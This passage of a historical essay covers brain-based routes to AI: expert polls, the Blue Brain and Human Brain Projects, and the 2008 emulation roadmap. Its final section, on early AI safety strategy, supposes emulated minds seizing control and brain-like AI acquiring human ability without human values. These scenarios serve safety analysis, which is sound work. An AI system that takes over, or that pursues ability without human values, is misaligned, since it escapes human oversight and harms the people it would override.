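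## How widely the expectation was shared: expert polls from 2006 to 2013

Bostrom, Kurzweil and Allen all tied the arrival of human-level AI largely to progress in brain science. Three polls from 2006 to 2013 give some idea of how many other people interested in AI shared this view. Reaching AI through brain science was a leading expectation among some groups but never a consensus, and support depended on who answered and which version of the approach the question described.

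### When scientists would understand the brain

In July 2006, Dartmouth College held a conference called AI@50, fifty years after a summer project there gave artificial intelligence its name. Participants answered multiple-choice questions using wireless handsets. The organisers did not publish the results, but Müller and Bostrom (2016) printed a selection in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*.

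One question was how soon we would understand the "basic operations (mental steps)" of the human brain well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought. Of the 89 people who answered, 5 thought we already did, 11 chose ten years, 9 chose 25 and 19 chose 50. Another 26 chose a hundred years or more, and 19 chose never. A similar question about the brain's architecture drew 110 answers, 27 of them within 25 years and 51 within 50.

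Kurzweil told the same conference that a machine would be able to pass the Turing test within 25 years, and many participants disagreed. His forecast also depended on brain science making enough progress by then, which only 28% of the voters on the first question expected. Bostrom's guess of 2012 had even less support, since only 18% chose ten years or less.

However, neither question was about whether AI requires an understanding of the brain. Someone who expected human-level AI by other means in 2030, and an explanation of the brain in 2100, would have voted with the pessimists. The poll is therefore better evidence of how optimistic respondents were about neuroscience than of whether they thought AI depended on it.

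A third question makes the answers harder to interpret. It asked when machines would simulate "learning and every other aspect of human intelligence", and only 23 of 123 voters chose a date within 50 years. Fifty chose a later date and fifty chose never. Yet 44 people had expected that within 50 years we would understand the brain well enough to simulate thought, so at least 21 of them did not vote for full machine intelligence in the same period. Perhaps they thought "every other aspect" would be much harder to simulate than thought. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* reports the AI researcher Luke Muehlhauser's suggestion that some voters may have taken the question to be partly about consciousness. He also pointed out that many voters were probably students. The conference had invited prominent researchers, including all the surviving participants of the 1956 project, but the published counts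 do not separate their votes from those of the students.

The speakers at AI@50 were divided too. Pat Langley argued that AI had to return to its roots in psychology to reach human level. Peter Norvig saw promise in searching the web's huge store of data, even if the resulting programs did not work the way people do. By then, statistical programs could translate between Arabic and English with reasonable accuracy, although nobody on the research team spoke Arabic.

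### How brain-like the first human-level AI would be

The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that had published the emulation roadmap, held a conference on machine intelligence in January 2011 and polled the participants. About 41% responded, returning 35 forms. The form defined human-level machine intelligence as the ability to take a person's place in almost any mental work, even work that depends on social skills, common sense or creativity in science.

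Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, reported the answers to the question "How similar will the first human-level machine intelligence be to the human brain?" Respondents had to circle the most likely of three options, and 32 did so:

- 8 chose "extremely close to biology", which meant whole brain emulation;
- 12 chose "substantially inspired by biology";
- 12 chose "completely artificial", which the form explained by comparing brains and machines to birds and planes.

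This question comes closest to testing the expectation, because it made each person pick one route. Twenty of the 32 respondents expected the first human-level AI to owe a good deal to biology, but two of the three options involved biology, so random answers would have produced about the same majority. Sandberg and Bostrom found the three-way split statistically indistinguishable from an even one. Random answers would produce a split at least this uneven about six times in ten.

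If the first human-level AI is developed from today's language models, the eight who chose emulation will have been wrong. Either of the other groups could claim to have been right, because these models consist of neuron-like units but do not learn by rules taken from the brain.

Emulation was more prominent in the answers to another question, which asked for a milestone that would mean human-level AI was at most five years away. Eight of the 24 answers in the report named an emulated or uploaded brain, such as a dog's or a monkey's. Another respondent chose agreement that we understand the core algorithms of the human brain. Other suggestions included passing the Turing test, matching a child of seven or eight, and building an AI that could do AI research, but nobody mentioned training a network on a large body of text.

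Sandberg and Bostrom called the poll informal and its respondents self-selected, and warned that visiting groups at the conference probably shared views. The host institute studies emulation, so attendees may also have taken emulation more seriously than most AI researchers do, and the next poll gives some evidence that they did.

### Which research would contribute most

Müller and Bostrom ran their own poll in 2012 and 2013. They invited 549 people from four groups and received 170 responses. They defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and asked which research approaches "might contribute the most" to it. Respondents could tick any number of 17 options, including these:

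| Option | Share of respondents who ticked it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Algorithms from computational neuroscience | 42.0% |
| Cognitive architectures | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster hardware | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Methods that nobody yet knows | 32.5% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% |
| Systems based on logic | 21.3% |
| No method at all | 17.8% |

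Cognitive science, the most popular choice, is the study of the mind and does not require examining brain tissue. Cognitive architectures are programs that combine abilities such as memory and planning in a single design. Many respondents therefore expected AI to need a theory of how people think, whether or not it came from neuroscience.

The shares for all 17 options add up to about 470%, so the average respondent ticked between four and five, and ticking neuroscience did not mean rejecting the others. Some people may have ticked both neuroscience (42.0%) and emulation (29.0%), so the share who ticked at least one of them lies somewhere between 42% and 71%. The published totals therefore do not show whether a majority ticked at least one of the brain routes.

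More than a third of respondents selected each of the main ingredients of today's language models (neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets), placing all three close behind neuroscience. But the totals do not show how many people selected all three, and those who did might not have expected that combination to be enough.

Respondents disagreed widely in the comments collected in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*. Argyris Dentsoras, who applied AI methods to engineering design, thought progress was "inevitably connected" to the quality of available models of human cognition and the brain. Another thought reverse-engineering the brain and inventing something new were equally worth trying. A third saw promise only in automatic learning, but thought it would need methods nobody yet knew. A fourth complained that the form had a box for neural networks but none for machine learning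 in general.

An earlier poll also found no agreement on a single method. Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010), in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, questioned 21 people at a March 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI). One question was whether it would be best to emulate the human brain as closely as possible. Probability theory did best among the specific technical approaches listed, but none won strong support from more than a few respondents. Most respondents favoured combining several approaches.

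### Who supported emulation

Müller and Bostrom's four groups differed sharply over emulation. Among attendees of two AGI conferences in Oxford, 46% selected it, while none of the respondents from a list of the 100 most cited living AI authors did. The other two groups were participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI and members of the Greek AI association.

The AGI attendees supplied 72 of the 170 responses and about two thirds of all the ticks for emulation, so the overall figure of 29.0% reflects the mixture of groups as much as expert opinion. Only 29 of the most cited authors replied, and none ticked emulation. Even if they were a random sample of leading researchers, that result would be compatible with true support of up to about 10%.

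Müller and Bostrom found no other significant differences between the groups in their choice of approaches. As far as such a small sample can show, leading AI researchers were about as willing as the others to expect useful algorithms from neuroscience, but had no interest in copying a whole brain. The approaches respondents chose, including the brain-based ones, had no relevant correlation with when they expected AI to arrive.

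The sample has other weaknesses. The response rate was 65% among the AGI attendees but only 10% among the Greek researchers. People who thought the idea misguided had little reason to answer, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a prominent critic of AI, refused to respond to "such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more responses, too few to show whether the sample was biased. Only three respondents gave biology, physiology or neuroscience as their main discipline, compared with 107 in computer science, so the poll provides almost no evidence of what neuroscientists expected.

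Müller and Bostrom included the question partly to make people think about what high-level machine intelligence involves before they guessed its date. They described the options as an eclectic mix and wrote that the particular choices were "not of much significance". The gap between computational neuroscience and neural networks is about four people and not worth interpreting, but the gap over emulation is much too large to dismiss.

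### Doubts about scaling in 2025

By 2025 the main dispute had shifted from the brain to whether existing methods could reach general AI with more computation and data. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked its community about this for a report on the future of AI research, and 475 people responded. Of these, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about 20% were students (AAAI, 2025).

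*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) recounts a survey in which 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported this as 76% of all 475 respondents doubting that large language models would scale to AGI, but the question covered every current approach. The percentage may also be based on fewer than 475 people, because respondents could choose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on AI with a physical body.

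The doubters' position on AGI looks weaker now that language models have solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, but it has not been disproved. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) attributes AI's recent success to scaling, which lately includes giving models more computation while they work on an answer, but it leaves open whether scaling is enough to go beyond human level. Whether the doubters were right depends heavily on what counts as a current approach. A doubter could call long chains of reasoning a new method, while a believer in scaling could call them a further use of computation, and the survey's wording allows either reading.

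Researchers' opinions on AI can also change quickly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes two large surveys, from 2022 and 2023, between which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. O'Donovan and colleagues object to surveys that treat AI researchers as experts on the future, because such surveys hide how uncertain and divided the researchers are. They contrast these with the AAAI survey, which asked scientists to consider their own field. However, the AAAI survey's question about scaling also called for a forecast.

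People can doubt that scaling will be enough without expecting the answer to come from the brain. Many respondents to the AAAI survey looked instead to symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought symbolic methods would have to make up at least half of the techniques for reaching human-level reasoning. Brain science also had support as a source of ideas. Among the 31% who answered on AI with a physical body, 80% agreed that its developers would benefit from concepts of embodiment in psychology, neuroscience or philosophy.

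## The Blue Brain Project and the Human Brain Project

Two European projects tried to simulate a brain on supercomputers. The neuroscientist Henry Markram founded the Blue Brain Project in 2005 at EPFL, the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne. He then led the early years of the much larger Human Brain Project, which ran from 2013 to 2023. He promised a simulated human brain within a decade, and the larger project's proposal also promised intelligent machines. Neither project produced the simulation he promised or contributed much to today's AI, but both left tools that neuroscientists use.

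### Rebuilding a patch of rat cortex

Markram was already a respected experimenter. In *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong*, published in Scientific American, the journalist Stefan Theil wrote that in 1994 Markram became the first scientist to record from two living neurons at the same time. But he grew frustrated that neuroscientists published tens of thousands of studies a year yet seemed to make little progress in understanding basic brain functions or treating brain disorders. His son's autism made the problem personal. He decided that somebody had to combine the findings in one working model.

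The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung wrote in Scientific American (*Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*) that IBM joined Markram in 2005 to show off Blue Gene/L, then the world's fastest supercomputer. The project's first target was a cortical column, a cylinder of cortex about half a millimetre across and 1.5 millimetres tall that contains a few tens of thousands of cells. Markram (2012) compared the column to the processor in a laptop and wrote that evolution had repeated the design until the skull had no more room. If so, a good model of one column would be a big step towards a model of the whole cortex.

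By 2008 his team had a column of 10,000 model neurons. When they gave it a simulated electrical pulse, activity spread between the layers and continued after the pulse ended, although nobody had programmed it to.

A full account of the method came only in October 2015. Markram, Muller and colleagues (2015), in *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry*, rebuilt a patch of the cortex that handles touch in a two-week-old rat's hind limb. They could not measure every cell and connection, so they measured a sample and used rules to fill in the rest:

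1. **Cell shapes.** They recorded from more than 14,000 neurons in slices of rat brain and stained them. Of these, 2,052 stained well enough to classify and 1,009 well enough to trace in three dimensions. The team sorted the shapes into 55 types and made varied copies of the traced cells.
2. **Positions.** They placed about 31,000 of these model neurons in a volume of 0.29 cubic millimetres, following estimates of how densely each type fills each layer.
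3. **Synapses.** The software looked for places where the branches of two neurons overlapped. It then kept only as many synapses as fitted the measured density of boutons (the swellings on an axon where synapses form) and the measured number of synapses between connected pairs. This produced about 8 million connections and 37 million synapses.
4. **Electrical behaviour.** Each neuron received a model that imitated recordings of its electrical type. Seung describes Blue Brain's model neurons as having hundreds of compartments, which approximate the effect of the millions of ion channels in a real neuron's membrane.

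A group of 31,000 neurons has about 960 million possible one-way connections, and the model includes fewer than 1% of them. The team had observed only a tiny sample of real connections, so the software's rules determined most of the connections in the model.

### What the model reproduced

Markram and colleagues then ran virtual experiments and compared the results with data they had not used to build the model. Without adjusting its parameters to match, they reproduced a range of findings from brain slices and living animals. They also found a sharp transition between neurons firing together and firing independently. They suggested that the cortex could process information in different ways by changing state around this transition.

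The model's success without tuning is good evidence that researchers can reconstruct much of a tissue's electrical behaviour from sparse data. It is weaker evidence that the wiring was right, because models with much simpler neurons also produce lifelike waves and sparse firing. The patch had no task to perform, so the experiments could not show whether it computed anything useful to a rat.

Seung had criticised the wiring before the 2015 paper appeared. He wrote that Blue Brain followed Peters' Rule, which holds that synapses form at random where axons touch other neurons' branches. Researchers had already found exceptions, and he expected many more. The 2015 model's limits on synapse numbers address part of this problem, but a model can have the right number of synapses and still connect the wrong cells.

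Blue Brain closed at the end of 2024 and declared its mission accomplished. The project's *Press Resources* reports that it had modelled 70 million neurons, about as many as a mouse brain contains, and 88 billion synapses. The models are detailed for most parts of the mouse brain and simplified for less well-known areas. The project's *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* states that they represent average tissue and "are not exact digital twins of a specific brain". In 2012, Markram had scheduled a complete rodent brain for 2014.

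The Open Brain Institute (2025), a not-for-profit organisation, took over the project's 18 million lines of software. It offers the software to other researchers through virtual laboratories, where they can build and simulate pieces of brain.

### A human brain within ten years

Markram made his best-known promise at a TED conference in Oxford on 22 July 2009. He said of simulating the human brain, "We can do it within 10 years", and offered to send a hologram to speak at TED when the simulation was finished. Orbiter's *Unfulfilled Promises*, published exactly ten years later, reported that he had not succeeded.

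Later in 2009 Markram fell out with IBM over a rival simulation. Dharmendra Modha, whose IBM group had announced a mouse-scale simulation in 2007, announced one on the scale of a cat's brain. Markram wrote to IBM's chief technology officer that it was a "scam" and "nowhere near a cat-scale brain simulation", and sent copies to reporters. He complained that Modha's model neurons were much too simple.

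Seung agreed that Blue Brain's neurons were more realistic, but he thought the letter cast doubt on both projects. He wrote that anyone can simulate a huge number of equations and call the result a brain, and that Markram had no well-defined criterion for success either. The term "cat-scale" referred to the size of Modha's simulation, but Markram was objecting to how faithfully it modeled a brain. Neither man could settle the dispute by showing that his simulation did something a cat does.

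Modha's group later built brain-like chips under SyNAPSE, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. In 2014 the group presented TrueNorth, a chip with a million simple electronic neurons.

Markram published a timetable for simulating the human brain. His team would move from the 2008 column of 10,000 neurons to 100 columns in 2011, a rodent brain 100 times larger than that in 2014, and a human brain 1,000 times larger again in 2023. These multiples imply 100 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has. Each step depended on a faster supercomputer, and the last required an exascale machine, capable of 10^18 operations per second.

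Critics objected that nobody could measure the brain's 100 trillion synapses. Markram replied that he did not intend to. He argued that a developing fetus builds a brain by following rules, so his team would find those rules and have a computer apply them. This resembles Kurzweil's argument from the size of the genome. Neither argument includes a date for finding the rules.

### Medicine, brain science and intelligent robots

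The European Commission started a competition in 2009 for research "flagships", each worth about €1 billion over ten years. It wanted to help European industry catch up with the United States in computing. The Human Brain Project and a project on the material graphene won in January 2013. A secret jury of 25 experts chose them from six finalists, and Theil could establish only that at least one juror was a neuroscientist.

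In its flagship proposal of October 2010, the Human Brain Project set out aims in three fields. In neuroscience, it would gather the world's data on the brain and build models at every level from genes to behaviour. In medicine, it would simulate diseases and test drugs on the simulations. In computing, it would produce technologies with "brain-like intelligence", leading eventually to "genuine intelligence for robots".

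Under the proposal, researchers would first connect detailed brain models on supercomputers to real or virtual robots, and watch how behaviour emerged as the robots adapted to their surroundings. They would then simplify the models while trying to keep useful abilities such as recognising complex patterns, making decisions and pursuing goals. Theorists would instead start from mathematical accounts of how the brain functions. The simplified designs would run on new hardware and control robots that could serve as carers, personal educators or butlers.

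This plan for intelligent butlers relied on reverse-engineering the brain through simulation, and its first step was very uncertain. The same document said that it would be "a major breakthrough" if a detailed model supported even simple behaviour, such as getting round obstacles or remembering the location of a reward.

It also expected early products in pattern recognition, categorisation and information retrieval. Markram wrote in June 2012 that computers still struggled to use context when interpreting a scene, and that the brain could be a good source of inspiration for engineers. Trained vision networks made their breakthrough at about that time and soon took over much of this work.

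### The open letter and the change of leadership

Markram and two colleagues formed the project's executive committee. In 2014 they cut a large part of its research on cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces abilities such as memory and perception, and a network of 18 laboratories left. That July, scientists sent the European Commission an open letter attacking the project's management and scientific direction. More than 150 signed at first, and the total soon passed 800. Peter Dayan, who directed computational neuroscience at University College London, told the Guardian that the drive towards a larger human brain simulation was "radically premature" (reprinted in Mind Matters, 2020).

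The project began a mediation process in September 2014. A committee of 27 scientists reviewed the dispute and, with two dissenters, agreed with the critics on almost every point. In its March 2015 report, the committee found that Markram and two other scientists controlled the distribution of money among 112 institutions, and that the board's decisions benefited projects led by its members. Markram also sat on all the boards that were supposed to advise him. The mediators added that the project had raised "unrealistic expectations" about understanding the brain and treating its diseases.

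The board of directors had already voted in February to replace the three-person committee with a larger body. The new management restored cognitive neuroscience and required every group, including Markram's, to reapply for funding every two years. It also focused more on data and software. Markram later said that parts of the neuroscience community had not been ready to unite behind a single vision.

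Bad management explains much of the Human Brain Project's turmoil, but the project would probably have missed its 2023 target even if it had been well run. Blue Brain had stable leadership and twenty years, and it ended with a partly simplified model of a mouse brain.

### What the project cost

The Human Brain Project received €607 million, of which €406 million came from the EU, according to Miryam Naddaf's Scientific American article *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*. Press reports often give the figure as €1 billion, which was the sum promised.

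The Human Brain Project's final brochure, *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience*, says that the €607 million includes contributions from partners, which fits Naddaf's breakdown. The EU therefore paid about two fifths of the widely cited €1 billion. However, the expert panel that reviewed the project for the European Commission described the whole €607 million as EU funding. Blue Brain was funded separately by the Swiss federal government.

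### Atlases, software and a trial in epilepsy

In *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), the Commission's panel praised the project's results, including a three-dimensional atlas of the human brain with more than 200 maps of different areas. Because the atlas draws on several people's brains, it can show how much each area varies between individuals. It also includes BigBrain, a reconstruction of one person's brain at nearly cellular resolution.

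The atlas is part of EBRAINS, an online platform with about 160 tools for finding data and running simulations. EBRAINS had 8,475 users in September 2023 and later passed 10,000. The Commission gave it another €38 million to continue until 2026.

The medical work that went furthest was on epilepsy. When drugs fail, surgeons can sometimes cure patients by removing the tissue where seizures begin, but they have to find it first. Researchers build a model of the patient's brain from scans, treating each region as a single unit with an equation for its overall activity. They adjust the model until it matches recordings of the patient's seizures, then use it to estimate where they start. A French trial recruited 356 patients to test whether this improves surgery, and the results were still pending when the panel finished its report in July 2024.

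Markram's original approach contributed little to this success. The epilepsy models leave out individual neurons, researchers tune them to each patient, and surgeons can check their predictions. According to Pipa and colleagues, the project's whole-brain models still cannot represent processes such as cognition.

### SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS

The project also supported two machines built to imitate networks of neurons. Conventional supercomputers typically needed several minutes to simulate one second of activity in a large, detailed network, which made it impractical to study learning over hours or days.

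SpiNNaker, developed in Britain, links a million small digital processors that exchange brief signals much as neurons do, and it runs at the speed of a living brain. BrainScaleS, which grew out of earlier EU research, uses analogue circuits that directly imitate the behaviour of neurons. It runs about 10,000 times faster than biology, so it can simulate a day of brain activity in about nine seconds.

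Both designs existed before 2013. The Human Brain Project paid for much of the software that turned them into services for outside researchers, and helped develop second versions. In 2020 SpiNNaker became the first machine to simulate a standard model of a small cortical circuit in real time. Teams later matched it on conventional supercomputers and graphics processors (GPUs), using newer technology.

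Neuromorphic hardware might eventually make AI cheaper to run, and a company in Dresden is selling SpiNNaker's successor. But a chip that imitates neurons still needs connection strengths, just as a conventional computer needs a program. One method the project developed for setting them, e-prop, borrows gradient descent, which was already working in AI. Gradient descent reduces a network's error step by step, and backpropagation makes it possible in ordinary networks.

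### Why a detailed simulation may compute nothing useful

Many neuroscientists thought that Markram's method would tell them nothing about memory or emotion even if he carried it out. Theil reports that they compared it to copying a computer's hardware atom by atom, which would teach the copier little about the software running on it. Taken literally, the comparison is too strong, because a perfect copy of a running computer would also run its software, and whole brain emulation relies on this. Markram's models instead combined averages from many animals with rules for whatever nobody had measured.

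Averaging can destroy what a network has learned. In the chain from the opening section, connection strengths of 3 and 0.5 turn an input of 2 into an output of 3, and so do strengths of 0.5 and 3. But averaging the two networks gives strengths of 1.75 and 1.75, which turn the same input into about 6.1. Brains of the same species share much of their layout, and an average should preserve that. But it is likely to lose the strengths of particular synapses, which what an individual has learned partly depends on.

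A model could make up for this by learning, but it would need a task to learn. Training improves an artificial network because each example gives an error to reduce. A simulation whose builders only check that its electrical activity looks realistic has no such signal to push it towards intelligent behaviour. Markram wrote that his first whole-brain simulations would not develop as a child does, and that his team would still need to build the mechanisms for them to change with experience. Builders of artificial networks begin with training, but Markram's plan left it until last, after researchers had connected the simulated brain to a virtual body and could "teach it skills and judge if it is truly intelligent".

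Simulating more neurons does not solve the problem on its own either. The neuroscientist Anne Churchland, quoted in Futurism's *Oversold Science*, said she could do her work with models of hundreds of thousands of neurons and did not see what 70 billion would add.

The projects' defenders reply that the aim was to build research tools and help patients. Markram described his simulated brain as a scientific instrument on which researchers would book time, as astronomers do on a telescope. It would hold what they knew and show them which experiments to do next. John Ngai, who directs the BRAIN Initiative, a large US brain research programme, told Naddaf that gathering data on this scale is defensible when the steps towards a big goal are uncertain. He considered EBRAINS a valuable tool. Dayan, who criticised the simulation, also supported the work on data and software.

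That is a reasonable defence of what the Human Brain Project became after 2015, and its early documents do mention infrastructure and medicine prominently. But it does little to justify the ten-year promise, which helped attract attention and perhaps money. Timothy O'Leary, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, told Naddaf it was unclear whether the project would have won funding "without some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal".

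### Little effect on AI

Pipa and colleagues point out that the original grant proposal did not mention "AI", although it described the same ambition in other words, as a hope "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain". The term appeared as AI grew into an industry. A later grant's summary, hosted by the University of Milan, says that economic advantage is "increasingly linked to artificial intelligence".

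In the project's last years, researchers designed learning rules closer to the brain's, tested them on vision, navigation and memory, and published many of the results in leading journals. Yet the panel judged the work on AI "quite fragmented" and found that it had little direct effect on the applications the proposal had foreseen. The robotics groups connected brain models to simulated robots, but by the end they had produced only a few examples that drew on the rest of the project.

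The projects did not settle whether simulating the brain could lead to AI, because neither produced what Markram thought necessary, a faithful simulated brain that learns in a body. They did show how much would have to go right before this approach could work, and AI developers went ahead without it.

Markram still expects AI to benefit from digital brains. He founded the company inait, which gets access to them through its partner, the Open Brain Institute. By its own account, inait is delivering "adaptive generalizable intelligence".

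### Human-scale simulations

Simulations have continued to grow. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) describes a basic model on the scale of the human brain that ran on about 14,000 GPUs. The simulation was 120 times slower than real time, mainly because the chips could not exchange signals quickly enough.

In November 2025 the Allen Institute in Seattle and Japanese researchers announced a simulation of a whole mouse cortex on the supercomputer Fugaku. The simulation has nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, and its neurons are much more detailed than those in the human-scale model.

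These simulations show that the number of neurons is no longer the main obstacle. But as with IBM's simulation of a cat's brain, a simulation can match a brain's size without matching its abilities. Researchers still have to assume much of the wiring in rodent models, because the largest piece of rodent brain anyone has imaged in enough detail is about one cubic millimetre. Schons considers no existing brain model fully accurate, even for the worms and flies whose connections researchers have mapped.

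Markram thought an exascale computer would be enough to simulate a human brain at the level of cells. The current record holder, LineShine, is more than twice as fast as that. As with Bostrom's and Kurzweil's forecasts, the hardware arrived roughly on schedule, but neuroscientists had not learned as much about the brain as the forecast required.

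## Emulation first: the 2008 roadmap, the 2011 workshop and the fear of neuromorphic AI

Markram's team modelled average brain tissue, whereas advocates of whole brain emulation wanted to copy a particular person's brain. Some people in the early AI safety community hoped that such copies would arrive before any other human-level AI, because a copied person would start out with human values. But they soon noticed that research aimed at emulation might first produce a brain-like machine that wasn't a copy of anyone and didn't share anyone's values.

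### Scan, interpret, simulate

The Future of Humanity Institute held a workshop on emulation in Oxford in May 2007, with specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology. Sandberg and Bostrom turned the results into their 2008 roadmap. It divides the work into scanning a brain, interpreting the images and running the resulting model. The interpreting software has to correct distortions, remove noise, trace the connections and estimate the parameters for each neuron's model. The emulated brain needs a simulated body and surroundings to supply sights, sounds, smells and touch.

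The roadmap also defines success mathematically. A system has a state x that changes from moment to moment according to a rule f, which depends on the current state and the inputs I, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)). It produces outputs O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system simulates the first if it gives nearly the same outputs for the same inputs. It emulates the first if it also follows the same rule f, apart from a relabelling of the states. For example, a printed multiplication table can give the same answers as a pocket calculator, but it doesn't go through the calculator's steps.

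This standard, applied strictly, is too hard to meet for a brain. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny initial differences between the copy and the original grow until the two do different things. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggested a softer standard, in which the copy's errors are smaller than the brain's own random noise. The copy would then behave as the original might have.

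They gave the central hypothesis the heading "Little need for whole-system understanding". The economist Robin Hanson, who took part in the workshop, later defended this idea to John Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality*. He said engineers need to know only how each type of cell processes signals, not why the whole arrangement works. He pointed out that people have built working replacements for parts of the body that exchange signals with the brain.

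Sandberg and Bostrom thought emulation had a well-defined goal, whereas AI researchers had no clear measure of how far they were from success. This is an advantage over Bostrom's 1997 forecast and Kurzweil's 2005 forecast, which had no known total to measure progress in brain science against. A brain has a definite volume, so a team scanning it can work out what fraction remains, as the genome sequencers could. But the advantage applies mainly to scanning, because nobody knew which properties of a neuron the software had to recover from the images. Sandberg and Bostrom called the choice of relevant properties a crucial issue.

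They presented the roadmap as a first draft and tried to follow a rule, proposed by the computer scientist Nick Szabo, that designers of untested technologies should list their assumptions along with experiments that could check them. The workshop had deliberately left out ethics and social effects, but the roadmap did list some benefits of the research. One of these, which safety researchers came to see as the main danger, was that partial results would help engineers build brain-inspired systems for pattern recognition and AI.

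### Why emulation looked safer

Safety writers of the time used the term "de novo AI" for AI designed without copying the brain. *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft #2* described emulation as reusing the software that evolution had already produced, whereas the makers of de novo AI would have to invent intelligence, at least in part. They would also have to give it acceptable goals, and it is hard to define fairness or happiness in a form that a program can follow. An emulation would not need these definitions, because it would have the original person's understanding of both.

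Anna Salamon (2011), in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, reported an informal poll at a workshop held with the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. The vast majority of participants thought emulation would allow a safer route to AGI. One person who attended such a workshop recalled that nearly everybody there, including Hanson and the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, hoped emulation would come first, and that the exceptions were people trying to build AGI themselves. The poll covered a small group, and people who go to such events don't represent AI researchers as a whole.

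Salamon, who worked at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), gave three ways in which emulations could make later AI safer:

- People already know a lot about human psychology. They could use it in advance to choose whom to copy, and to design institutions in which emulations have good reasons to behave well.
- Emulations could run fast and in many copies, which would make it easier for them to monitor later AIs that were less like people. At 1,000 times human speed, an emulation would have about six weeks of thinking time for each hour that an AI ran.
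- Fast emulations could do far more thinking for each unit of computing power available for AI research. This would favour designs that rest on deep theory over designs that rely on brute force.

Moore's law illustrates the third point. If computers double in speed every 18 months, an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed experiences 1,500 years between doublings. Its experiments would seem to run very slowly, so it would have an incentive to work things out before running them.

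In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon applied this to an arms race. She said the United States was four years ahead of the next country in building a nuclear bomb. If a project with the same lead reached emulation first and ran its researchers at 1,000 times human speed, they could do 4,000 years of work on safety in that time.

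The 4,000 years are an upper limit rather than a prediction. The leading project would need enough hardware to run at that speed, and some safety work requires experiments that thinking cannot replace. Emulated researchers could also spend the time building a dangerous AI. Critics in online discussions of the strategy argued that emulation gives more time to everybody who has it, so it doesn't obviously improve the odds that safety research finishes first. Defenders replied that safety researchers start far behind and that a race among emulations would at least be fairer. They added that a group with a large lead in emulation would already have most of what it wanted from AI and could wait without losing much.

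Salamon did not think a world of emulations would be stable. Emulated researchers could design AGI faster than people could, and a government might restore its emulated workers from saved copies whenever their loyalty weakened. A group of copies of one person might take over. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) examined groups of related copies whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group. Such groups might override human values, but their unity might also help solve problems that require global coordination.

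The choice of whom to emulate also makes the promise of human values less reassuring. People deciding through public debate might choose to copy unusually ethical people, whereas employers would choose profitable ones. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes an economy in which emulations do almost all the work and competition is fiercer than today. Daniel Eth (2017) points out in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* that these emulated workers would probably be smarter, more careful and better coordinated than people are now, which should help with AI safety. But the competition might also lead firms to treat safeguards as luxuries.

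### How research on emulation could backfire

Even if emulation is the safest kind of AI, it doesn't follow that people should try to speed it up, and Salamon was least certain about this inference. She wrote that emulation needs hardware, brain imaging, and computational neuroscience to interpret the images. She expected computational neuroscience to be the bottleneck and suggested that more funding might help, but added that all three inputs "also speed up brain-like AI".

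The worry was that neuromorphic AI would arrive before emulation because it requires copying only part of how the brain works. Suppose neuroscientists discovered the cortex's learning rule while scanners could still image only a cubic millimetre of tissue. Emulation would be far off, but an engineer could put the rule into a program straight away. The engineer would leave out whatever did not seem to help with learning, possibly including the brain structures behind compassion, so the result could have human-like ability without human values. And because the engineer had borrowed the rule without fully understanding it, the program might have no clear design that anyone could check for safety.

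One reader of the 2011 workshop's report questioned whether neuromorphic AI would come first, since a programmer with good model neurons would still have to work out how to assemble them into a mind, as a programmer with transistors does. Another replied that neurons, unlike transistors, are already adapted by evolution for intelligence, and that the brain is a working example of how to arrange them. Researchers would also be able to simulate some of the brain's simpler parts long before they could simulate all of it. This makes neuromorphic AI more likely to come before emulation, but doesn't establish how much sooner.

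*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* has since restated the worry in a stronger form, arguing that nobody can reach a whole emulation without producing partial ones, which would give AI developers dangerous capabilities. The post compares this with AI safety research that worked openly on the forerunners of AGI and, it says, sped up AI without finding out how to make it safe. The comparison is suggestive, but partial emulations help developers only if they offer something that training does not already supply more easily.

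### The 2011 workshop's advice

The Singularity Institute discussed the question at a two-day workshop after the 2011 Singularity Summit. The participants' estimates gave a roughly 14% chance of a good outcome, which they called a "win", if de novo AI came first. Some readers of the workshop report thought even this was too optimistic.

Despite that low figure, the group's best guess was that humanity should not accelerate emulation technologies. The tie-breaking reason was that work on emulation would, if anything, bring superintelligence sooner, and the participants thought an earlier arrival would make a good outcome less likely, other things being equal. According to the report itself, the method used to collect the estimates had many shortcomings, so neither the 14% nor the advice is strong evidence.

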